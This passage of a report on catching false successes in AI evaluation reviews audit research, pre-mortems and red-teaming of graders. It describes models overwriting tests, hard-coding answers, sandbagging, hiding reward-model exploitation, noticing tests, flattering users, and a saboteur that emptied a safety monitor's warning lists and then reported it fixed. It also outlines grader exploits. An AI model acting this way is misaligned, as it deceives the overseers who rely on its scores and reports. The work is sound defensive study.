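Because officials audited people at random, the experiment also measured how much tax people evaded and on which kinds of income. According to *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people evaded tax on 37% of the income that only they reported, but on just 0.3% of the income reported by a third party, such as an employer or bank. Auditing only suspicious returns could not have produced these rates. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) attributes the low overall rate of evasion more to third-party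 reporting, which makes cheating difficult, than to moral reluctance.

A result that the agent records itself is the nearest equivalent in AI testing to self-reported income. For example, one program in Liu and colleagues' benchmark simply filled in a diagnostic with zero. If the Danish pattern holds for such results, a grader that computes them independently would prevent more false passes than occasional audits of the agent's figures.

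### Random and targeted inspections of workplaces

Random selection also makes it possible to find out whether inspections help. If inspectors visit only the most dangerous workplaces, those workplaces may still have more injuries than the rest afterwards, even if the visits helped. Or injuries may fall by chance after an unusually bad year, and the inspectors may wrongly get the credit.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by comparing 409 California workplaces that officials chose at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) said in testimony to the US Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no harm to employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.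 The study compares inspection with no inspection, so it does not show that random inspections work better than targeted ones.

Later work by the same researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), suggests the opposite. It examined a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme that allocated some inspections at random. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a drop of 9%. Using machine learning, the researchers estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most, and nearly that many by inspecting those likely to have the most injuries.

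These gains are calculated from past data, and OSHA did not test the new rules in practice. However, the rules were compared with a programme that was already selective. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* explains that the programme concentrated on workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Even within that group, better targeting could apparently prevent many more injuries. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers recommend the approach to other agencies that can inspect only a tiny proportion of the sites they oversee.

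However, the evidence for targeting came from random inspections. The researchers could estimate where a visit would help most because some inspections were assigned at random. The same applies to an AI team that uses a monitor to flag transcripts. Reading the flagged transcripts will usually correct more scores per hour than reading random ones, but a team that reads only flagged transcripts cannot find out whether a different flagging rule would have been better.

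### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit also fails if the auditor has a reason to report good news. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report by an outside auditor whom they choose and pay. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years.

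About half of the plants kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. The flat fee was high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically within about ten days. The engineers came from colleges that never audited this class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors for clients. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

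Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For particulates, a type of air pollution, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, while the engineers' visits found 59% above the limit. The auditors' readings also clustered just under it. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
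|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks | 39% | 14% |

A regulator that followed up only bad readings would have missed the false readings, because they were among the good ones. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of a proper one, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

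The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from having better auditors. The plants also polluted less. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of plants within the limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central pay or repeat checks. Two comparisons outside the randomised design give some hints. Reported pollution levels jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors at plants under the usual system also reported more accurately after engineers had recently checked one of their other clients.

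Olken's study contains a smaller example of the same problem. Some villages received anonymous comment forms for reporting problems with the road project. When schools distributed the forms, missing spending fell by between 5 and 9 percentage points, depending on the analysis, though not all of these estimates were statistically significant. Missing spending did not fall when neighbourhood heads connected to the village government distributed the forms, and the comments that came back were more favourable. The heads had apparently given the forms to people likely to approve of the project.

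AI evaluation has similar conflicts of interest. Developers supply the transcripts that Terminal-Bench's judge reads, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under an arrangement like the one in Gujarat, someone other than the developer would assign the evaluator, pay it from a shared fund and draw the sample. Another group would reread a random share of the transcripts the evaluator had cleared. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply elsewhere. But repeat checks should be easier for AI in one respect, because a transcript doesn't change between readings as pollution can between visits. If two readers disagree about a transcript, at least one has made a mistake or they are using different standards.

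An AI judge has no fee to lose, but it may have other biases. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* lists several documented ones, including a judge's preference for its own output. It also cites large evaluations in which judges gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated a task, with agreement above 0.95, but were systematically biased. Running the same judge twice therefore can't replace a repeat check by a person or an unrelated model.

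## Do pre-mortems and reviews of successful projects find hidden problems?

Random audits sample runs that have already finished, when the model may already have learned a hack, but a team can hold a pre-mortem before the run starts.

### The procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for business projects. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
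2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

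Participants in a pre-mortem assume that the project has failed and explain why, rather than discussing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary risk discussion. Naming faults is the task, so people can do it without seeming difficult. In one of Klein's cases, a team was to supply algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another case, an executive brought up a deadline that nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute kickoff meeting.

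In both cases, a participant already knew about the problem, and the exercise got them to talk about it. Such exercises will probably help less with a hack that nobody on the team has thought of.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) describes how contractors at US nuclear sites have refined the procedure. They invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project, and allow up to 20 minutes of silent writing. At the end, each person gets three sticky notes to put on the risks that worry them most. They hold the session early, because people feel less guilty about criticising a plan before their colleagues have put much work into it.

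### A pre-mortem for a training run

Suppose a team is about to train a coding model on 200 environments of equal size and expects the average pass rate to rise smoothly from 30% to 60%. If the leader announces a spectacular failure, people will probably think of crashes and collapsing scores, which the team would notice anyway. So the leader says instead that the pass rate rose exactly as planned, the company released the model, and the gain then proved false. The team might write down causes like these and turn each into a check:

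| What went wrong | Check before launch |
|---|---|
| The model replaced the tests | Submit an empty program and one that overwrites the test function. Both should fail. |
| The finished solution was on the machine | Tell an agent to find the answers without solving the tasks. |
| Nobody could do some of the tasks honestly | Have a person try a sample, using only the files and passwords that the model will get. |
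| The average hid one hacked environment | Feed the dashboard invented results in which one environment jumps from 2% to 90%, and see whether an alert goes off. |
| The monitor missed the hack | Mix transcripts of known hacks with honest ones and count how many of each it flags. |
| The grader could read the model's private reasoning | Read the exact input that the grader receives in 100 trial episodes. |

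These causes are realistic. Qwen3-4B learned to replace its tests, and Anthropic trained a model on tasks that opened on a login screen but supplied no password. The dashboard needs a separate check because a jump from 2% to 90% in one of 200 environments raises the average by only 0.44 percentage points, too little to notice on a rising curve.

Each check also needs a person responsible for it and a result that would delay the launch. For instance, the team might agree to postpone the run if the monitor flags fewer than 45 of 50 planted hacks. It is easier to agree on that number before anyone knows the result.

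Even when a team has thought of the right cause, its check can fail. Anthropic's did when it relied on older models to find computer-use environments that could be hacked. The agent that searches for leaked answers should ideally be as capable as the model will be at the end of training, but a developer training its most capable model so far has no such agent.

### More reasons, and the 30% figure

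Articles about pre-mortems often repeat the claim that the method improves foresight by 30%. In Klein's version, imagining that a future event has already happened makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it. He credits this finding to 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. They did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results do not support the claim that people identified reasons "correctly". A team that would have listed ten causes might list thirteen, but the three extra ones could all be far-fetched.

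Other methods may produce as many reasons as pre-mortems do. When 72 people evaluated their groups' plans for an engineering task, those who did a pre-mortem produced about as many reasons and solutions as those who imagined a worst-case scenario. In a later comparison with 82 people and a more complex, unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem did produce more reasons.

The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which *The premortem* describes in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and counted those above 70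 points on both as quality risks.

The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check whether teams had foreseen the severe problems that the original project missed, and the pre-mortem teams did better at this too. This check comes much closer than a count of reasons to measuring whether teams identified reasons correctly.

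This is still one experiment with one scenario, and 101 people in teams of that size make only about 17 to 25 teams. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the comparison, reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, so it apparently did not do better on every measure.

### Lower confidence

Researchers have shown more consistently that pre-mortems make people less confident in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. *The premortem* also summarises this study.

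Klein was testing his own method there, but the effect has also appeared in studies without him. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan to respond to a security breach by requiring everyone to change their password within five days. Confidence fell more among students who imagined the plan had failed than among those who imagined it had succeeded or those who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence changed by similar amounts whether people did the pre-mortem alone or in a group, but an experiment that small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

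Lowering people's confidence is an improvement only if they were too confident. Suppose a team gives its plan an 80% chance of success when such plans succeed 60% of the time. A pre-mortem that lowers the estimate to 60% corrects it, but one that lowers it to 40% leaves the team just as wrong in the other direction. The lockdown and password plans were hypothetical, so nobody could compare the students' confidence with actual results.

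The largest set of experiments, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), found a side effect. It included three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. People predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy-football results, set health goals, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined a bad result and explained it, while others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told which kind, or skipped the exercise.

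The pre-mortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result. But people doing it were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. They then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction, but were no more likely to take it than the other groups.

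These were individuals thinking about their own predictions and goals, whereas Klein's method involves a team and a manager who revises the plan afterwards. Even so, the result is a reason to be strict about what goes on the list. An entry such as "The benchmark happened to suit our model" gives a training team nothing to fix. If the leader asks how the team could have found that out, someone may suggest setting aside a second benchmark before the run.

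### Fewer failures

Few studies have measured whether teams that hold pre-mortems fail less. *Premortem light* (2016) reports one such study, with 48 members of Michigan Tech's officer-training programme. They worked in small teams on six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, fixated less while solving problems and made significantly fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall.

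This is evidence of better performance, but it comes from a small experiment on short physical tasks. A team on a challenge course also finds out quickly when its plan has failed, but in a training run with a false gain, every visible metric may be good. A team that left the right cause off its list could therefore go months without a reason to add it.

The longest field record comes from the Savannah River nuclear site, where EFCOG examined 39 pre-mortems. Each took about three hours, and together they identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. In the projects that went on to compile a formal risk register, 313 of the 425 entries (74%) came from the pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews of each part of the work. EFCOG concluded that the method was far more efficient than the alternatives and recommended it to other sites.

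That comparison favours the pre-mortem because it always came first and got credit for the obvious risks, while the later reviews could add only what was left. About the same proportion of the risks found by each method were serious, so a team that stopped after the pre-mortem would also have missed roughly a quarter of the serious ones. EFCOG counted the risks that teams identified but did not report how many later materialised or how many failures the teams prevented.

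### Reviewing what went well

Teams can also review their work after it is finished. Armies and companies call this an after-event or after-action review, and often hold one only when something has gone wrong. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, compared two groups of soldiers doing a series of navigation exercises. After each day of training, one group reviewed both its failures and its successes, while the other reviewed only its failures. The group that reviewed both improved significantly more.

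Ellis and Davidi also examined the soldiers' mental models of what had led to each result. At the start, both groups' models of their failures contained more ideas, and more connections between them, than their models of their successes. This fits the evidence on outcome bias and suggests why reviewing successes might help. A soldier who reached the right hill may never have asked whether they had chosen the route well or had got there by a lucky wrong turn.

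Ellis and Davidi call their study a quasi-field experiment. In quasi-experiments, people are usually not assigned to groups entirely at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some of the benefit may also have come from extra time, if reviewing successes as well as failures took longer. The experiment supports the claim that people learn more when they also study what went well, but it did not test whether such reviews expose false successes, because the successes the soldiers reviewed were presumably real.

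Companies can hold reviews without acting on them. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It*, a summary of a 2005 management article, argues that after-action reviews disappoint in most companies. It describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a project that had already stumbled twice and realised the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again.

An AI team could make a review of a successful project more useful by keeping its pre-mortem list. Suppose a training run ends with the planned pass rate of 60%. The team goes back to each cause of failure it imagined and asks what evidence now rules it out. If one cause was leaked solutions, and an agent has searched all 200 environments and found none, the team can move on to the next cause. A good pass rate doesn't rule out leaked solutions, because a leak would have produced the same rate.

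The team can also compare the result with predictions it wrote down before launch. For example, it might have expected easy tasks to improve first and hard ones slowly. If most of the gain instead came from hard tasks in a single week, the team would want to read that week's transcripts, even if the final pass rate matched the plan.

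## What do red teams find in graders and models that look sound?

A pre-mortem lists faults that a system might have, while a red team attacks the system to find actual faults. AI developers and evaluators use red teams on graders, ideally before anyone relies on the scores, and on trained models that have done well in ordinary tests.

### Attacking a grader

A grader that marks honest work correctly may still give full marks to an attempt that does nothing. To find out, a red team tries to get a high score without doing the task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a loop of three AI agents:

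1. A hacker looks for a way to pass without solving the task, and runs it to confirm that the grader accepts it.
2. A fixer changes the grader so that it rejects the exploit.
3. A solver checks that the new grader still accepts honest solutions.
4. The hacker attacks the new version, and the loop starts again.

The solver is needed because a grader that rejects everything would be impossible to hack. Repeating the loop matters because blocking the easiest exploit often exposes the next one.

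On KernelBench, the benchmark behind Sakana AI's inflated speedups, this loop cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%, even though it had not used them. After Gemini 3 Flash repaired the KernelBench graders, two stronger models' success rates at exploiting them also fell, from 76% and 61% to 0%. This is more encouraging than Anthropic's experience with older models that overlooked hackable environments. But on 77 command-line tasks, Gemini 3 Flash only reduced a stronger model's success rate from 39% to 17%, perhaps because each task has its own tests, so a patch for one does little to protect the others.

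*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that attacks whole benchmarks. A coding agent reads the benchmark's code and maps where the grader handles anything a tested model could change. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw seen in past incidents, such as answers stored where the model can access them, or a grader that runs in the same environment as the model's work. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the official evaluation.

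BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, its exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the grader accepted test results from an environment that the submitted code could alter, so one short settings file could make every test report a pass. An earlier Berkeley audit, which Rajan cites, had confirmed 45 exploits in April.

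The exploits were limited to information and actions available to a tested model, but BenchJack designed them after reading the grader's code. A nearly perfect score therefore shows what a model could do if it knew the grader's weaknesses, not what models usually do.

Wang, Li and colleagues also used BenchJack in a repair loop, which reduced the share of hackable tasks on four benchmarks from nearly 100% to under 10%. After at most three rounds, BenchJack could no longer hack any task in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, though a different attacker might still succeed. The team chose these four benchmarks because they had no fatal design flaws, so benchmarks with such flaws may need a redesign.

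### How many tasks accept a wrong solution

Other red teams have attacked tasks one at a time. For *Terminal Wrench* (2026), researchers ran more than 40,000 attempts to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. The attackers were three leading models that could not see the grader's code, according to *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026). The models passed 4,848 times, and an AI judge classified 75% of these passes as hacks. People checked the first 49 environments in which the judge had found a hack, and confirmed a hack in all 49.

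Rajan attacked SWE-bench Verified by having Claude Sonnet 4 try to write incorrect fixes that would pass the tests. It succeeded on nine of 49 tasks on the first try, and on five more after two further rounds in which it could learn from its failures. Rajan also made a single attempt on each of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments, and 16 of them gave a usable result.

| Audit | Tasks attacked | Tasks that accepted a hack or wrong fix |
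|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Wrench* | 1,860 | 331 (18%) |
| *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* | 1,968 | 323 (16%) |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* | 1,860 | 409 (22%) |
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | 49 | 14 (29%) |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym | 16 | 4 (25%) |

The first three rows are not independent evidence, because all three papers describe a collection of 3,632 hacking transcripts and seem to count the results of largely the same search in different ways. Rajan's samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the SWE-bench Verified figure runs from about 18% to 42%. The 49 tasks also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. However, a more persistent attacker would probably have broken more tasks.

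Rajan checked whether these weak tests raise scores by looking at the results of 134 models that others had submitted to the benchmark. Among tasks that human developers had rated similarly difficult, the models' pass rates were 14 points higher on the 14 hackable tasks than on the other 35, with a confidence interval of about 12 to 16 points.

That interval is too narrow, because all 134 models attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 hackable tasks were easier in ways that the difficulty ratings missed, almost every model would do better on them, and adding more models would not correct for this. If pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between random groups of 14 and 35 tasks would have a standard error of about 11 points, so a 14-point gap could easily be chance. Rajan's audit is good evidence that the tests are weak, but only suggestive evidence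 that their weakness raised scores.

### Faults that survive review and repair

Tasks still need red-teaming after careful human review. Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 received an average of three hours of human review each, and an AI agent tried to cheat on every one. Later audits still found faults. In one task, the agent had to recover lost changes to a website, but copies of the finished files were in a folder it could read. The tests compared only the contents of the files, so an agent could pass by copying the finished ones.

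*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI auditor could find such faults by reading the tasks and the records of earlier runs. The auditor found 14 of the 21 faults in Terminal-Bench 2 that the maintainers had fixed independently. In a larger audit without records of runs, it reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks.

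Many of these faults make valid work fail. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Verified, average scores rose by nearly 10%. A benchmark needs both reviewers who check whether tasks are fair, since they tend to find tests that are too strict, and attackers who try to pass, since they will find tests that are too lenient.

The repair can also be a false success. Rajan had an AI model write new tests to block the exploits, and an AI judge concluded that 10 of 11 faulty tasks were fixed. Rajan then ran eight of the tests the judge had approved, and only one worked as intended. Six rejected the official fix, including one that required a function to do the opposite of its purpose, and the eighth could not run. The judge had reasoned correctly about what the tests would check if they worked, but it had not run them.

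Rajan added a rule that each new test had to accept the official fix before the judge saw it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed this check. Without those tests, only three of the 11 tasks would have counted as repaired, but letting the model try again raised the number to nine. A test can still pass the check and reject a different fix that is equally good.

### A model trained to please its graders

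A sound grader cannot undo what a model has already learned from a flawed one. A model that has learned to exploit its graders may also look good in any test that uses similar graders, so auditors have to investigate the model itself.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden fault in a model. They trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, which are AI graders trained to predict what people will prefer, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, an exercise researchers call an auditing game.

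*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, whereas the team that failed could only send it prompts. The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious material and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. It also helped to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it concealed less.

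One team's failure is weak evidence about the value of access. People can't replay the game once they know the answer, but AI agents can because each run starts afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with similar tools won 13% of the time, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools were again those for searching the training data and interpreting the model's internals. The agents may do worse on other models, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop them.

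### Petri and the problem of realism

Anthropic built another agent to test a model broadly by holding hundreds of conversations with it at once. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, although people had to read many suspicious transcripts to get that result. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a public tool for the same kind of work. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools in a conversation with the model under test. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones.

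In the first trial, with 14 models and 111 scenarios, some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing, sometimes even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models were following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm, which a score alone would not have revealed.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise, so its good result is only an apparent success. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes rewriting the scenarios and adding a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. Models that recognise a test without mentioning it could still go unnoticed.

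In the more realistic scenarios, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for, which looked like an improvement. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more routine material.

Newer methods test models with material from real use. According to Anthropic, an addition to Petri 3.0 can run tests with the same instructions and software that the model has in deployment. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* starts from public records of ordinary coding sessions and has the model continue them. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that no AI developer controls it.

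### Success rates in AuditBench

To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favoured Russian interests in policy discussions, and another hard-coded the expected test answers into its programs and presented the programs as complete solutions. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

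| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and changes to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

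The three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. Other tools distracted it. The supposedly honest versions of the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

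Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. For the models that wrote the test answers into their code, a sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to the inputs and outputs of programming problems. That was a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

How the developers had planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received only mild training against confessing. The rate was 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had received stronger training against confessing. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

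Even these rates overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the investigator could not wrongly flag a sound one, and a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to find out which was correct.

### Concealed and open sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute included sound models in a game about sandbagging, which means hiding a capability. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is the good result, so a model that sandbags produces a false success. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which scored below their true ability on some tests. The red team trained these two to imitate a weaker model, and gave other models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

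The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three sound models to be sandbagging. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average.

In the second phase, however, training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to get a true score, even when nobody can tell whether the model was hiding anything.

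Auditors did much better when the faulty models did not hide their faults. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work and included two that were not saboteurs. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who audits real Claude models then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly.

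In one transcript, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the functions that load the monitor's warning signs return empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed. With this change, the monitor would run without crashing but detect nothing.

Petri's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri's judge had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but the overall summary and average scores did not show it. If 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 and the rest average 2, the average is only 2.04. The researcher found most of the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

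The researcher also knew that the game was about sabotage, whereas a real auditor does not know what kind of fault to expect. Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that sabotage openly.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

All these success rates come from faults that researchers planted, usually by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this makes the faults artificially easy to find. In 33 such models, the subject of the extra training was visible in their internal activity, even when they were processing unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects and should leave weaker traces.

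In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects whether auditing tools can identify it. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their auditing tools was an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. On average, it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, 16.3% in models that had picked it up by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% in models where the researchers had blended it into a normal stage of training.

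Adding unrelated training data did not reliably make the quirks harder to find, although the 2025 paper recommends it to make planted faults more realistic. The tools generally worked best when they could compare the model with a version without the quirk, which auditors of a real model may not have. Szablewski and colleagues used very small models, and they did not plant quirks through reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic graders, where many reward hacks arise.

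Planting a fault can also change the model in other ways that reveal the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether the model otherwise remains capable and natural. It lists earlier projects, including the March 2025 game, that reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared.

But planted faults may sometimes be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained models specifically to deceive auditors, so these models may be harder to catch than one that learned to sandbag by accident. A model that learned by accident might also reveal its plan in its written reasoning. The games are therefore better for comparing tools than for estimating how many natural faults an audit would catch. Developers could supplement them with saved versions of models that had natural faults, such as the version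 of Mythos Preview that addressed notes to "the reviewer". Like other collected cases, these may be easier than average to find.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Red team members are told to find fault, even if they privately think the system is fine. Psychologists have studied the same arrangement in group decisions, where a "devil's advocate" argues against the favoured plan. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk summarise earlier research as showing that groups perform better with a devil's advocate than when they rely on expert advice without any conflict. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also favoured devil's advocates over expert advice alone.

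Sincere dissenters seem to help groups more than devil's advocates do. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the role, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. Groups with the sincere minority produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates. An earlier study had suggested that a devil's advocate mainly prompts people to think of more arguments for their original view, which may explain the difference.

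These experiments were about discussion, where a critic has to persuade people. A red team that gets full marks with an empty program has less need to persuade anyone, because anyone can run the program and see the score. Sincerity probably matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, as when a reviewer has to decide whether an odd transcript is worth another day's work. A developer could give that job to someone who already doubts the result.

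## What do checks after release find that launch metrics missed?

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had doubts about the update, but OpenAI gave more weight to good test results.

### The GPT-4o update

The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

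The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the model did well on offline evaluations (fixed tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat) and in a small A/B test, which, like those at Bing, compared old and new versions using users' ratings and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Researchers at OpenAI were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against these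 results and launched the update because users seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because users' ratings had also become part of the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them in a test, whether or not its advice has improved. As with the Bing bug that raised revenue, the numbers could be accurate even if the product was no better.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised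 to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. Its broadest commitment was to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. A tester who feels that something is off may be reacting to a fault that nobody has named yet, which a sycophancy test could miss.

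### What a thumbs-up measures

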